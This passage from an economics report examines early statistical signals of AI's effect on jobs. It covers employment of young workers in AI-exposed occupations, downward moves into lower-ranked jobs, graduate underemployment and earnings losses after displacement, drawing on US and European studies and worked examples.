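The relationship is strong over 25 years but hard to use as a quick warning. One percentage point of US employment is now about 1.6 million jobs, far more than most occupations have. Average age also moves slowly. In the earlier example, employers in an occupation with 100,000 workers halve their hiring of beginners from 6,000 to 3,000. If the average worker is 42 and the average beginner is 23, the occupation's average age rises by about 0.6 years in the first year. The American Community Survey (ACS) would include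 about 1,000 of these workers, and the sampling error for their average age would be around 0.4 years in each annual survey, so the effect of the hiring cut would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

Average age can also rise because people retire later or because a large generation is getting older. Comparing an occupation with the whole workforce corrects for some of these effects, but not for a change in retirement specific to that occupation. The indicator's main advantage is that it needs only two ordinary questions, about age and occupation, so it can be used for countries and decades without payroll data.

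Young people's share of new hires should react faster than average age. In the ADP sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated with a fall of 1.06 percentage points in this share between 2019 and 2025. However, relative to other occupations, the share in exposed occupations was also 0.43 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, so starting from 2019 makes the later decline look larger.

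### The results from ADP payrolls

The August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the most detailed study of entry-level employment and AI. They sorted occupations into fifths using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, then tracked headcount by age at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with November 2022 as the baseline.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general collapse. Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The kept-pace gap compares the two:

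0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a gap of 19 percent.

For every 100,000 young people in AI-exposed jobs in November 2022, there were about 89,000 in June 2026. There would have been 110,000 if these jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones. The gap of 21,000 combines a decline of 11,000 with 10,000 in missed growth.

The calculation assumes that, without AI, exposed jobs would have grown as fast as less exposed ones. That overstates the loss if young people who couldn't get exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead and added to their growth. If all of the 10 percent growth in less exposed jobs came from such people, those jobs would otherwise not have grown, and the gap would be 11 percent instead of 19. The true gap is probably between 11 and 19 percent, if exposed and less exposed jobs don't differ in other ways.

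Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths directly, this time using firms present since 2018:

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

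Only the youngest group's estimate clearly differs from zero. This group's employment also fell 14.5 points behind in the second most exposed fifth of jobs, but only 1.3 points behind in the middle fifth. Employment therefore dropped somewhere between moderate and high exposure rather than declining steadily as exposure rose. This supports comparing broad groups of jobs instead of relying on small differences in exposure scores.

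The decline extended beyond a few large occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed fifth of occupations, but in only about 30 percent of the most exposed fifth. Five other exposure measures gave falls of 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth. How people use AI also seems to matter. Occupations with one standard deviation more automated use of Claude had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30.

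Both hires and separations have fallen since 2022 across all age groups and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones, so more departures can't explain the employment gap between them. Hiring rates, however, fell further in the highly exposed jobs. This is what one would expect if employers were shrinking their junior staff by not replacing people who leave. It doesn't rule out layoffs elsewhere, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of benefit claims that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

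A general hiring slump could produce part of the same pattern. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and the number of workers aged 22 to 25 depends more on current hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference is smaller. They also found that base pay hardly changed, which is consistent with several explanations.

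Measured consistently, the kept-pace gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but these aren't comparable with the current 19 because they came from a different method that adjusts for conditions at each firm. Treating the three headline figures as a trend makes the gap seem to have widened faster than it did.

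For the most exposed fifth, the firm-adjusted estimate of the fall in young workers' employment has shrunk from about 11 percent in the August 2025 version to roughly 7 percent. When the researchers applied their original rules for selecting firms to the new data, the fall was about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held steady at 10 to 12 percent.

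The estimated size of the decline also depends on how researchers handle missing job titles. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent when the researchers filled gaps from workers' earlier or later records, and by 8 percent when they dropped workers without a title. Both methods show a decline, but the 4-point difference is too large to ignore when the estimate is used to set a warning threshold.

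Some evidence suggests that the decline was larger where people use AI more. In the states with the heaviest use of Claude, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lightest use. States with heavy use probably also have different industries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

The ACS is the most important check on whether the national change is this large, and its gap between the most and least exposed fifths is far smaller than the one in the ADP sample. A breakdown by sector for 2022 to 2024 shows where they disagree:

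| Sector | Gap in the ADP sample (percentage points) | Gap in the ACS (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |

Only the ACS figures for professional services and for education, health and public administration differ clearly from zero. Sector mix explains little of the disagreement between the ADP and ACS samples. Professional, information and financial services employ 34 percent of young workers in the ADP sample and 21.5 percent in the ACS, but if the ADP sample had the ACS's mix of sectors, its average gap of about 13 points would shrink by only about 2 points.

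Education, health and public administration matter more. In the ACS, employment of young workers in these sectors grew much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Part of the gap comes from the survey's new population weights, and in unweighted counts it shrinks to 11.2 points. Even so, young people may have found exposed work in hospitals, schools and government while private offices were hiring fewer of them. A payroll sample with few public, health or education employers would miss most of those jobs.

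### Other American evidence

*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which draw on job records covering more than 97 percent of private employment (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022). The QWI does not record occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states, such as software publishing in Texas, by their exposure to AI. After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

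The main cause was a drop in hiring. This included backfill hiring, which replaces people who have left and which fell abruptly compared with backfill hiring of older workers in the same industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employers were hiring into a smaller workforce, as in the example above.

Tucker's result counters the objection that the ADP study found a decline only because exposed entry-level jobs had moved from large established firms to small new ones. Tucker's national records cover nearly all private employers, so they would still include those jobs. But every industry mixes exposed and unexposed jobs, so an industry comparison should show a much smaller effect than an occupational one. Yet Tucker's 12 percent fall is close to the ADP study's 15 percent for July 2025. Either the effect on exposed jobs is very large, or something else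 also reduced hiring of young people throughout these industries. Tucker found some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Household data point the same way but more weakly. Atkinson and Yamco sorted occupations in the Current Population Survey (CPS) into thirds by exposure to AI. The share of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5 percent. Employment in the other groups, young and old, was steady or rose. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed also reported that total employment in the most exposed tenth of sectors had fallen 1 percent since late 2022, and that young employees accounted for a disproportionate part of the decline.

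The Current Population Survey (CPS) records what young people were doing before they took a job, which payroll data doesn't. Using the CPS, Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in young workers moving from jobs exposed to AI into unemployment. Unemployed young people whose previous jobs were exposed found work at about the same rate as other groups. But young people entering the labour force became less likely to find a job in a highly exposed occupation within their first month. That rate fell by more than 3 percentage points after a peak in November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed occupations held steady.

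This is useful evidence that employers had cut back on entry-level hiring, and it explains why layoffs and unemployment by occupation show so little sign of displacement. But the groups are small, so Atkinson and Yamco averaged each series over twelve months. A sudden change in hiring would therefore take a year to show up fully.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey to count how many people aged 22 to 25 each month started a job they did not have the month before. They compared starts in the quarter of jobs with the highest observed exposure to starts in jobs with none. About 2 percent of young workers started unexposed jobs each month throughout the period. The rate for exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed jobs was on average 14 percent lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 had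 no such decline.

The 14 percent estimate is only just statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't enter exposed jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to school, and surveys often misrecord job changes. Anthropic also corrected the chart of these results after publication because it had reversed the labels of the two groups, TechInformed reported. The estimate would be weak evidence on its own, but it is strengthened by three other studies, two of them with different data, that also found fewer young people entering exposed jobs.

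The estimated start of the decline differs across these studies. Tucker dates it to the months immediately after ChatGPT's release, Atkinson and Yamco's rate for young entrants peaked a year later, and Massenkoff and McCrory's series diverged later still. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring started to fall about six months before the release, so he doubts that AI was the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also doubt it. A very early start would be surprising if employers cut hiring only after AI had taken over some of the work, but less surprising if they acted on expectations of what AI would do. Because the start date is uncertain, nobody can yet say how long this signal took to appear.

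Other evidence shows no special decline for beginners. IntuitionLabs, a software company, quotes researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who found from job advertisements that junior and senior hiring in highly exposed occupations was moving "broadly in parallel". Some advertisements are for jobs that employers don't intend to fill, but this result still conflicts with the age pattern in the payroll data. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the weak market for young graduates to low hiring across the economy. It finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries, which employ about a tenth of college-educated workers.

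### Europe and the wider picture

Bagnoli and colleagues compared the United States with the European Union using online résumés collected by Revelio Labs. They followed large firms from January 2021 to October 2025 and grouped workers by seniority. After 2022, early-career employment fell in both regions, with larger declines where exposure to AI was higher. Once they accounted for events that affected a whole firm, the declines in the two regions were similar in size. In the European Union the decline was more closely tied to entry-level jobs, while in the United States it was concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations.

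The similar totals give little support to the idea that employers cut hiring first mainly because workers are hard to dismiss. Dismissing people is generally harder in the European Union, so one might then expect a larger effect on beginners there. But résumés are a weak source for this question. A graduate without a job may not have a profile yet, and Revelio's seniority groups are based on a model's estimate rather than a person's age. The sample of large firms also leaves out any jobs that moved to small ones.

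Bagnoli and colleagues also review studies from individual countries. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink found that employment losses were concentrated in junior positions and came from reduced hiring, much as in the American payroll data. In Finland, Kauhanen, Maliranta and Nurmi used records of the whole population and found no detectable difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Such records avoid the gaps in payroll samples and résumés, so this is the strongest evidence against a general decline in exposed work. However, two years may have been too short for an effect to appear, and an average across all ages could hide losses among beginners, just as total employment does in the ADP sample.

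Another study in the same review, by Johnston and Makridis, found signs that employment and wages had risen in more exposed sectors as workplaces adopted earlier AI tools. This is compatible with the American evidence on young workers, because a whole sector can grow while it hires fewer beginners.

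## Moves into lower-ranked jobs as a signal

The unemployment rate misses people who settle for a lower-ranked job, but analysts can measure this occupational downgrading by comparing job changers' new occupations with their old ones. Graduates just starting work have no old job, so analysts compare each graduating class's jobs with those of earlier classes.

### An index for people who change jobs

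The index starts with a ranking of occupations by median wage in a year before generative AI, such as 2021. An occupation's rank is the percentage of workers whose occupations had a lower median wage. The downgrading index is the average change in rank among people who change occupation:

index = sum of (new rank − old rank) ÷ number of movers

Here are three invented movers:

| Old job | Old rank | New job | New rank | Change |
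|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 60 | Office clerk | 32 | −28 |
| Customer service representative | 30 | Shop assistant | 14 | −16 |
| Bookkeeper | 45 | Accountant | 77 | +32 |

The index is (−28 − 16 + 32) ÷ 3 = −4. Two of the three people moved down, but the bookkeeper's promotion offsets most of their combined drop, so it helps to also publish the share of downward moves.

A value of −4 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people usually move up over a career. Suppose that before 2022, movers from both the exposed occupations and less exposed ones gained 3 points on average, and that movers from the less exposed occupations now gain 1 point. The index has then fallen by 7 points for the exposed occupations and by 2 for the less exposed ones, so the decline is 5 points larger for exposed workers.

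The index also leaves out workers who don't move. Imagine 100 workers, of whom 10 move up by 20 points each year and 5 move down by 20. The index is the net gain of 100 points divided by the 15 movers, or about +6.7. If both kinds of move become half as common, the index stays at +6.7, although half as many people move up. If the net gain were divided by all 100 workers instead, the result would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. This matters now because Ahn and Carollo found that moves between employers had declined most among highly exposed workers.

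### First jobs and graduate underemployment

New entrants have no previous job to compare with, so the closest equivalent to a downward move is a drop in the average rank of first jobs between successive classes in the same field. If computer science graduates started at an average rank of 85 in 2022 and 78 in 2026, the later class started 7 points lower. The classes must be from the same field because the overall average would also change if more students chose nursing and fewer chose history.

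This comparison is slow to make with American data because the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) does not record what graduates studied. The annual American Community Survey does, but its results are published much later.

A simpler and faster measure is the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not normally require a degree, which economists call underemployment. The main American series is the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The New York Fed counts an occupation as a college job if at least half of the people in it say a degree is necessary.

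That single dividing line misses a lot. If a computer science graduate becomes a recruiter instead of a programmer, the rate may not change, because both may count as college jobs. A graduate may also count as underemployed while earning good money in a job that needs no degree. According to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), the Fed cautions that underemployment need not mean low-paid or unskilled work, and that some graduates gain experience this way before moving on. The Fed used to report separately on the better non-college jobs, but that series ended in 2023. It publishes results by field of study only for the latest year, so comparing classes requires old editions or the raw data.

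### Where the measurements go wrong

Coding errors can easily outnumber real moves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers change occupation in a month, and coders assign a wrong new occupation to 5 percent of the other 980. The data then contain 49 false moves and 20 real ones. For workers in well-paid occupations, random errors tend to look like downgrading, because more occupations rank below theirs than above. This is a particular problem for jobs exposed to AI, which pay more than average. If the error rate is constant, comparing one year with another removes most of the bias, but the CPS's planned move to online answers could change the error rate.

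Occupations also change rank as their wages change. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues' *Career Values for Labor Markets* (2024), a study of robots, counts a worker as moving "down" if average real pay in their occupation and state falls by at least 10 percent. This includes people who never changed jobs, so the measure mixes falling wages with moves into lower-paid work. Using fixed ranks from before generative AI avoids that problem, but those ranks can become outdated. If translators' pay has since collapsed, a translator who leaves for a job that used to rank lower may now earn more, but the index still records a loss. Analysts could calculate the index with both old and current ranks and compare the results.

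New occupations have no earlier rank. In June 2026, Revelio Labs (2026) found that the fastest-growing destination among people changing careers was AI project coordinator, with AI engineer and data centre technician also in the top five. Because some of these moves are probably promotions, a simple count of career changes is a poor substitute for the index. Learning News reports Revelio's estimate that 38.5 percent of Americans who changed jobs in 2025 also changed job category, up from 35 percent in 2019, but this figure doesn't separate moves into higher-ranked jobs from moves into lower-ranked ones.

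The CPS also loses people who move house. Some of them leave for better jobs and others because they can't find one, so the bias could be in either direction. Résumé data still cover people who move, but applicants often leave out stopgap jobs. Petrova and colleagues also exclude jobs that lasted less than six months, which removes much of the temporary downgrading that an early indicator should detect.

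Work can also get worse without a change of job. A translator who now corrects machine drafts for a lower fee still has the same title, so the index misses the change. Surveys that ask people what they do at work could detect it. Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class*, describe a German survey of this kind, with about 30,000 respondents per round. Between 1979 and 1999, work within occupations became more complex, especially where computers spread quickly, which is the opposite of downgrading.

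There is evidence that American employers asked for more skills in the same occupations after the 2007 recession. This could distort the underemployment rate. If employers start demanding degrees for office managers, more office managers may say that a degree is necessary. Once the Fed updates its classification, the underemployment rate could fall even though the work hasn't changed.

Recessions are the hardest problem because they push people into worse jobs regardless of technological change. Excluding recession years would not solve this, because it would also exclude most of the displacement. Jaimovich and Siu report that 88 percent of the fall in routine employment per person occurred within twelve months of a US recession. Before the late 1980s, routine jobs soon returned after a recession, but since then they have not. Whether the lost jobs come back is a useful test, but analysts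 cannot apply it until the recovery.

### Where workers went during earlier automation

The decline of routine work moved some people into higher-ranked jobs and others into lower-ranked ones. In *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, Cortes (2016) used a survey that interviews the same American families over many years. As Jaimovich and Siu describe it, the analysis covered about 6,000 male heads of household of prime working age from 1976 to 2007. The most able routine workers, judged by their earning power, were the most likely to move into professional and managerial jobs, while the least able were the most likely to move into manual service jobs, such as cleaning. People in the middle were less likely to leave routine work.

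The average change in rank could have stayed near zero throughout, with promotions cancelling out demotions. Workers who stayed in routine jobs also fell behind in relative pay. The pay advantage of routine jobs over manual service jobs shrank by 17 percent, and Cortes found that over the long run wages grew more slowly for those who stayed in routine work than for those who left. This doesn't prove that leaving helped, since the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it means that a small number of downward moves doesn't show that workers are doing well.

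Results also differ by the kind of routine work. *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) found that routine office workers, many of them educated women, tended to move up. Less educated people fared worse. *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu) found that the groups with the largest falls in routine employment also accounted for much of the growth in low-paid manual work and in people without jobs. In the paper's model, automation alone explained only a small part of these changes. Many people in these groups were young and may never have held a routine job, so an index of job changers would have missed them. Such an index would more easily have detected former telephone operators, who more often ended up in lower-paid occupations.

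Robots provide the most direct evidence that automation can block promotion. Petrova and colleagues analysed more than 18 million American résumés from 2000 to 2017. They calculated a "career value" for each occupation, meaning the earnings someone in it can expect over a whole career:

career value = current wage + 0.85 × average career value of next year's possible occupations

The average weights each occupation, including the worker's current one, by the chance that the worker will be in it next year. The factor of 0.85 gives later earnings less weight.

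Suppose clerks earn $40,000 and managers earn $80,000, and managers never change jobs. A manager's career value is $80,000 ÷ 0.15, or about $533,000. If a clerk has a 10 percent chance of becoming a manager each year, the clerk's career value is about $363,000. If that chance drops to 5 percent, the value falls to about $326,000, a loss of about 10 percent without a pay cut or a change of job.

One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values in an area by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. To separate the effect of robots from local conditions, Petrova and colleagues predicted American adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. Their later summary, *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), attributes about two thirds of the loss to lower wages and one third to worse career paths. The estimate for career paths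 holds wages constant, so it does not count pay cuts as moves.

The losses from worse career paths were largest for workers with 6 to 20 years of experience. Those with five years or less were partly protected, perhaps because they could still change direction. Current evidence suggests that AI mainly affects beginners, but a warning system that followed only graduates could miss a technology that affects people in mid-career.

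### Present evidence on graduates

The latest New York Fed figures are consistent with graduates settling for lower-ranked jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates fell from 5.6 percent in March 2026 to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, its lowest level in more than a year. Underemployment rose from 41.5 percent in the first quarter to 42.5 percent in the third.

But that explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Unemployment fell by only 0.4 people per 100 recent graduates in the labour force. Even if all of them took non-college jobs, underemployment would rise by only about a quarter of a point. The rest of the increase must come from other changes in who works where, or from chance. If the CPS reaches about 2,000 employed recent graduates a month (a rough guess from its sample size), the standard error for one month is about 1.1 points. A quarterly average is somewhat more precise, but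 a one-point rise could still be noise.

The longer record is also reassuring. The Economic Policy Institute observed earlier in 2026 that the share of recent graduates in non-college jobs had risen only slightly over three years and was still lower than in 2017, before generative AI existed. That comparison uses the New York Fed's series, so it is not independent evidence. It also doesn't rule out a recent effect from AI, because graduates in 2017 may still have been suffering from the previous recession, and the rate might have fallen further without AI.

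The Institute's other main argument is weaker as evidence about downgrading. It finds that 85 percent of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023. Services, which include waiting tables and cleaning, grew fastest, by 6.2 percent, and employ 12.5 percent of young graduates. Office support employs another 9.9 percent. We would expect these two groups to grow if more graduates were taking jobs below their training, so their growth isn't evidence against downgrading. Excluding them lowers the 85 percent figure to about 63 percent.

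The Institute also points out that unemployment rose by similar amounts among young people with and without degrees, although graduates' jobs are much more exposed to AI. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for graduate unemployment, but a graduate who takes a job in a café may leave a non-graduate out of work, which would spread the rise in unemployment across both groups.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among new graduates entering the labour market in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. This is good evidence against a large, sudden rise in unemployment, but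 it doesn't show whether graduates are taking worse jobs.

### Where call-centre workers go

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, is one of the few recent studies that follow workers out of an occupation exposed to AI. Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

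Of the people who moved out of call centres in those countries, only 10.8 percent moved up to jobs in technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Revelio reports where people went but gives no comparable figures for earlier years. If about 11 percent of leavers also reached the better jobs in 2019, the chance of moving up has not fallen, although more people may now need to do so. Call centres have always had high turnover, and a worker who quits for a sales job closer to home has not been displaced by AI. Repeating the calculation for 2015 to 2019 would make the study much more useful as a signal.

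The decline isn't universal either. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment in the Philippines is still growing and reached about 1.9 million workers in 2025. That industry includes much more than call centres, so both accounts can be right. But the article identifies entry-level opportunities as the industry's challenge.

### How early the signal could arrive

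Downgrading usually follows a cut in hiring, because people first spend time looking for the job they want. It can still appear before unemployment rises, or when it doesn't rise at all. The New York Fed published its third-quarter figures within six weeks of the quarter's end, so publication adds little delay.

The greater delay arises because the series covers six years of age and so combines several graduating classes. If the newest class has a non-college share 6 points higher than the class it replaces, the overall rate rises by only about 1 point in the first year. If later classes do equally badly, the rate rises by about another point each year, and the change would probably take around two years to stand out from sampling error. Tracking the newest class separately would show the full 6 points at once. The sample would be a sixth as large and the standard error about 2.4 times as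 high, but the signal-to-noise ratio would still be more than twice as high.

An index of job changers would probably be slower. Petrova and colleagues checked their results against the CPS and found that the chance of moving up in real wages within a year had fallen by only 2 percent between the early 2000s and the 2010s, which is too gradual to see from one year to the next. They propose tracking moves between occupations to spot disruption before it fully develops, but their 2024 study had results only up to 2016. Their method also averages each year with the years on either side, so an estimate for 2026 would have to wait for data from 2027.

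## Earnings losses as a signal

People who move to a lower-ranked job usually earn less, and the loss can last for years after a layoff or a poor start to a career. Economists call this lasting loss earnings scarring. Studies of scarring show how much displaced workers lose in earnings, but they take years to complete. Pay data can give faster signals, although pay in jobs exposed to AI can rise even while employers need fewer people.

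### How economists measure scarring

Comparing someone's pay just before and after a layoff understates the loss, because pay would normally have grown and may already have dropped before the layoff. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) dealt with both problems by using Pennsylvania's wage records from 1974 to 1986. It followed people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left after the firm had lost 30 percent or more of its staff, and compared their earnings each quarter with those of workers who kept their jobs throughout.

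A shorter account by the same researchers, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), illustrates the method with people who lost their jobs in late 1981. The table gives average annual earnings in 1987 dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs | $21,900 | $19,800 | −$2,100 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,700 | $27,800 | +$3,100 |
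| Difference | −$2,800 | −$8,000 | −$5,200 |

The estimated loss is $5,200 a year, more than twice the drop in the displaced workers' own earnings. A comparison starting in 1981 would miss about $2,100 of this, because the displaced workers had already fallen behind by that much by then.

To combine people who lost their jobs at different times, Jacobson and colleagues used an event-study equation:

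yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t.
- αᵢ is a constant for each worker, which accounts for permanent differences such as talent.
- γₜ is the effect of quarter t on everyone's earnings, for example during a recession.
- xᵢₜ describes the worker's age and sex, and β measures how earnings vary with them.
- Dᵏᵢₜ is 1 if the worker left the firm exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k refer to quarters before the departure.
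- δₖ is the average effect of displacement on earnings k quarters after the departure.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

For someone who left in the first quarter of 1982, D⁴ is 1 only in the first quarter of 1983, so δ₄ measures the loss one year later. For workers who kept their jobs, every D is 0, and their earnings show how pay would have changed without displacement. The sum starts 20 quarters before the departure, so the equation can also detect losses from before the worker left.

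Five years after leaving their jobs, the displaced workers still earned less than expected, by about 25 percent of their former pay, with little sign of further recovery. Their earnings had begun to fall behind about three years before they left. Unemployment explained at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower earnings in later jobs.

These results are for an unusual group, since such long-serving employees made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally. In an earlier version of the study (Jacobson and colleagues, 1992), people who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years. The comparison group also had unusually secure jobs, since it included only people who stayed with one employer through 1986. On the other hand, the researchers left out the roughly 25 percent of long-serving leavers who never reappeared in the state's wage records.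 Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points, though some had probably moved to another state.

Later evidence also shows large and lasting losses. According to Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021), people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010 at first earned about half their previous pay and still earned 15 percent less after five years. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) traces most of the loss during the Great Recession to lower hourly wages, probably because workers had lost specialised skills or a job that suited them unusually well.

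### When technology is the cause

Earnings fall further after a job loss when technology is changing the occupation. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They measured this change by how much more often job advertisements in an occupation asked for computer or software skills. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they compared advertisements from 2007 and 2017 and took earnings from a survey of displaced workers. People without the new skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use their old ones.

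A simplified version of their model shows why some displaced workers gain while others lose. Suppose an occupation pays $50,000, and new software raises the pay for new jobs in it to $55,000. Displaced workers who can use the software gain $5,000. Those who can't must take other work at $35,000, a loss of $15,000. Displaced workers lose money on average if more than a quarter of them can't use the software, because at exactly a quarter the losses (25 percent × $15,000) equal the gains (75 percent × $5,000).

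These losses would be hard to find in ordinary statistics. In an online appendix, Braxton and Taska report that the occupations with the fastest-rising software requirements kept about the same share of total employment, and that average earnings grew faster in them than in other occupations. An analyst tracking only headcount and average pay would have concluded that workers in these occupations were doing well. Using patents and US earnings records, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues also found, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, that technologies that complement workers raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but older and highly paid people already working there tended to lose earnings.

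A Goldman Sachs study tried to isolate job losses caused by technology. Fortune (2026) reports that it followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980. Over the ten years after a job loss, real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Part of the 5-point gap could reflect the kinds of people who work in shrinking occupations.

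The average loss looks much smaller when researchers follow everyone in a declining occupation, including those who keep their jobs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used American occupational handbooks to find occupations that had shrunk by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s. It compared Swedish workers who held those jobs in 1985 with people of similar age, education, income and location in other occupations. From 1986 to 2013, those who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total. The gap was about 2 percent when the comparison group did similar work in similar industries.

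Even 5 percent over 28 years adds up to about 1.4 years of average pay. The lowest-paid third of workers within each occupation lost more, at 8 to 11 percent. Unemployment explained about a third of the working time lost and retraining just under a tenth. Sweden's heavy spending on helping displaced workers may have limited the losses, but the researchers found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

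*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records of what private non-financial firms spent on automation. Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts, so the researchers could compare workers' earnings before and after a large investment. Over five years, the firm's existing workers lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or just under 2 percent a year. They worked fewer days, while an earlier version of the paper, *Automatic Reaction*, reports little change in wage rates. The published version found larger losses among older workers and those with a middle level of education, but no such losses when firms invested in computers.

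The Dutch and Swedish figures suggest that gradual displacement harms existing workers less than a mass layoff does. But they average over many people who never lost their jobs, so they don't rule out large losses for those who did. Neither estimate counts the people whom employers would otherwise have hired.

### Starting work in a weak market

Researchers measure scarring among new workers by comparing people who entered the labour market in good and bad years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian graduates who started work in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less. The gap halved within about five years and disappeared after ten. Graduates recovered partly by moving to better-paying employers. Kahn (2010) found longer-lasting losses among white American men who left college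 in the 1980s. Each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered their wages by 6 to 7 percent at first and by about 2.5 percent fifteen years later.

These estimates may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Openings usually return after a recession, and graduates can then move up. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior posts, fewer graduates may be able to do so. But a graduate shut out of one occupation could still enter another that is growing, which is harder when the whole economy is weak.

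### Faster signals from pay

Nobody can measure the five-year earnings loss of a worker displaced in December 2026 until the end of 2031. Early losses aren't a reliable substitute. In Pennsylvania, workers displaced from finance, insurance and real estate earned 18 percent less than expected in the first year, but only 3.5 percent less in the fifth. In transport, communications and utilities, the loss was 31 percent in the first year and 33 percent in the fifth. The fall in earnings before a layoff doesn't help much either, because analysts learn only afterwards which workers were about to lose their jobs.

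Average pay is available much sooner, but it can rise simply because employers hire fewer low-paid beginners. Suppose a company halves its number of beginners and also cuts everyone's pay by 3 percent:

| | Beginners | Experienced staff | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 at $50,000 | 10 at $90,000 | $70,000 |
| After | 5 at $48,500 | 10 at $87,300 | $74,367 |

Average pay rises by 6 percent, although nobody gets a raise. Analysts who kept the original mix of half beginners and half experienced staff would correctly find a 3 percent fall. Something similar may have happened among software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. They suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid engineers.

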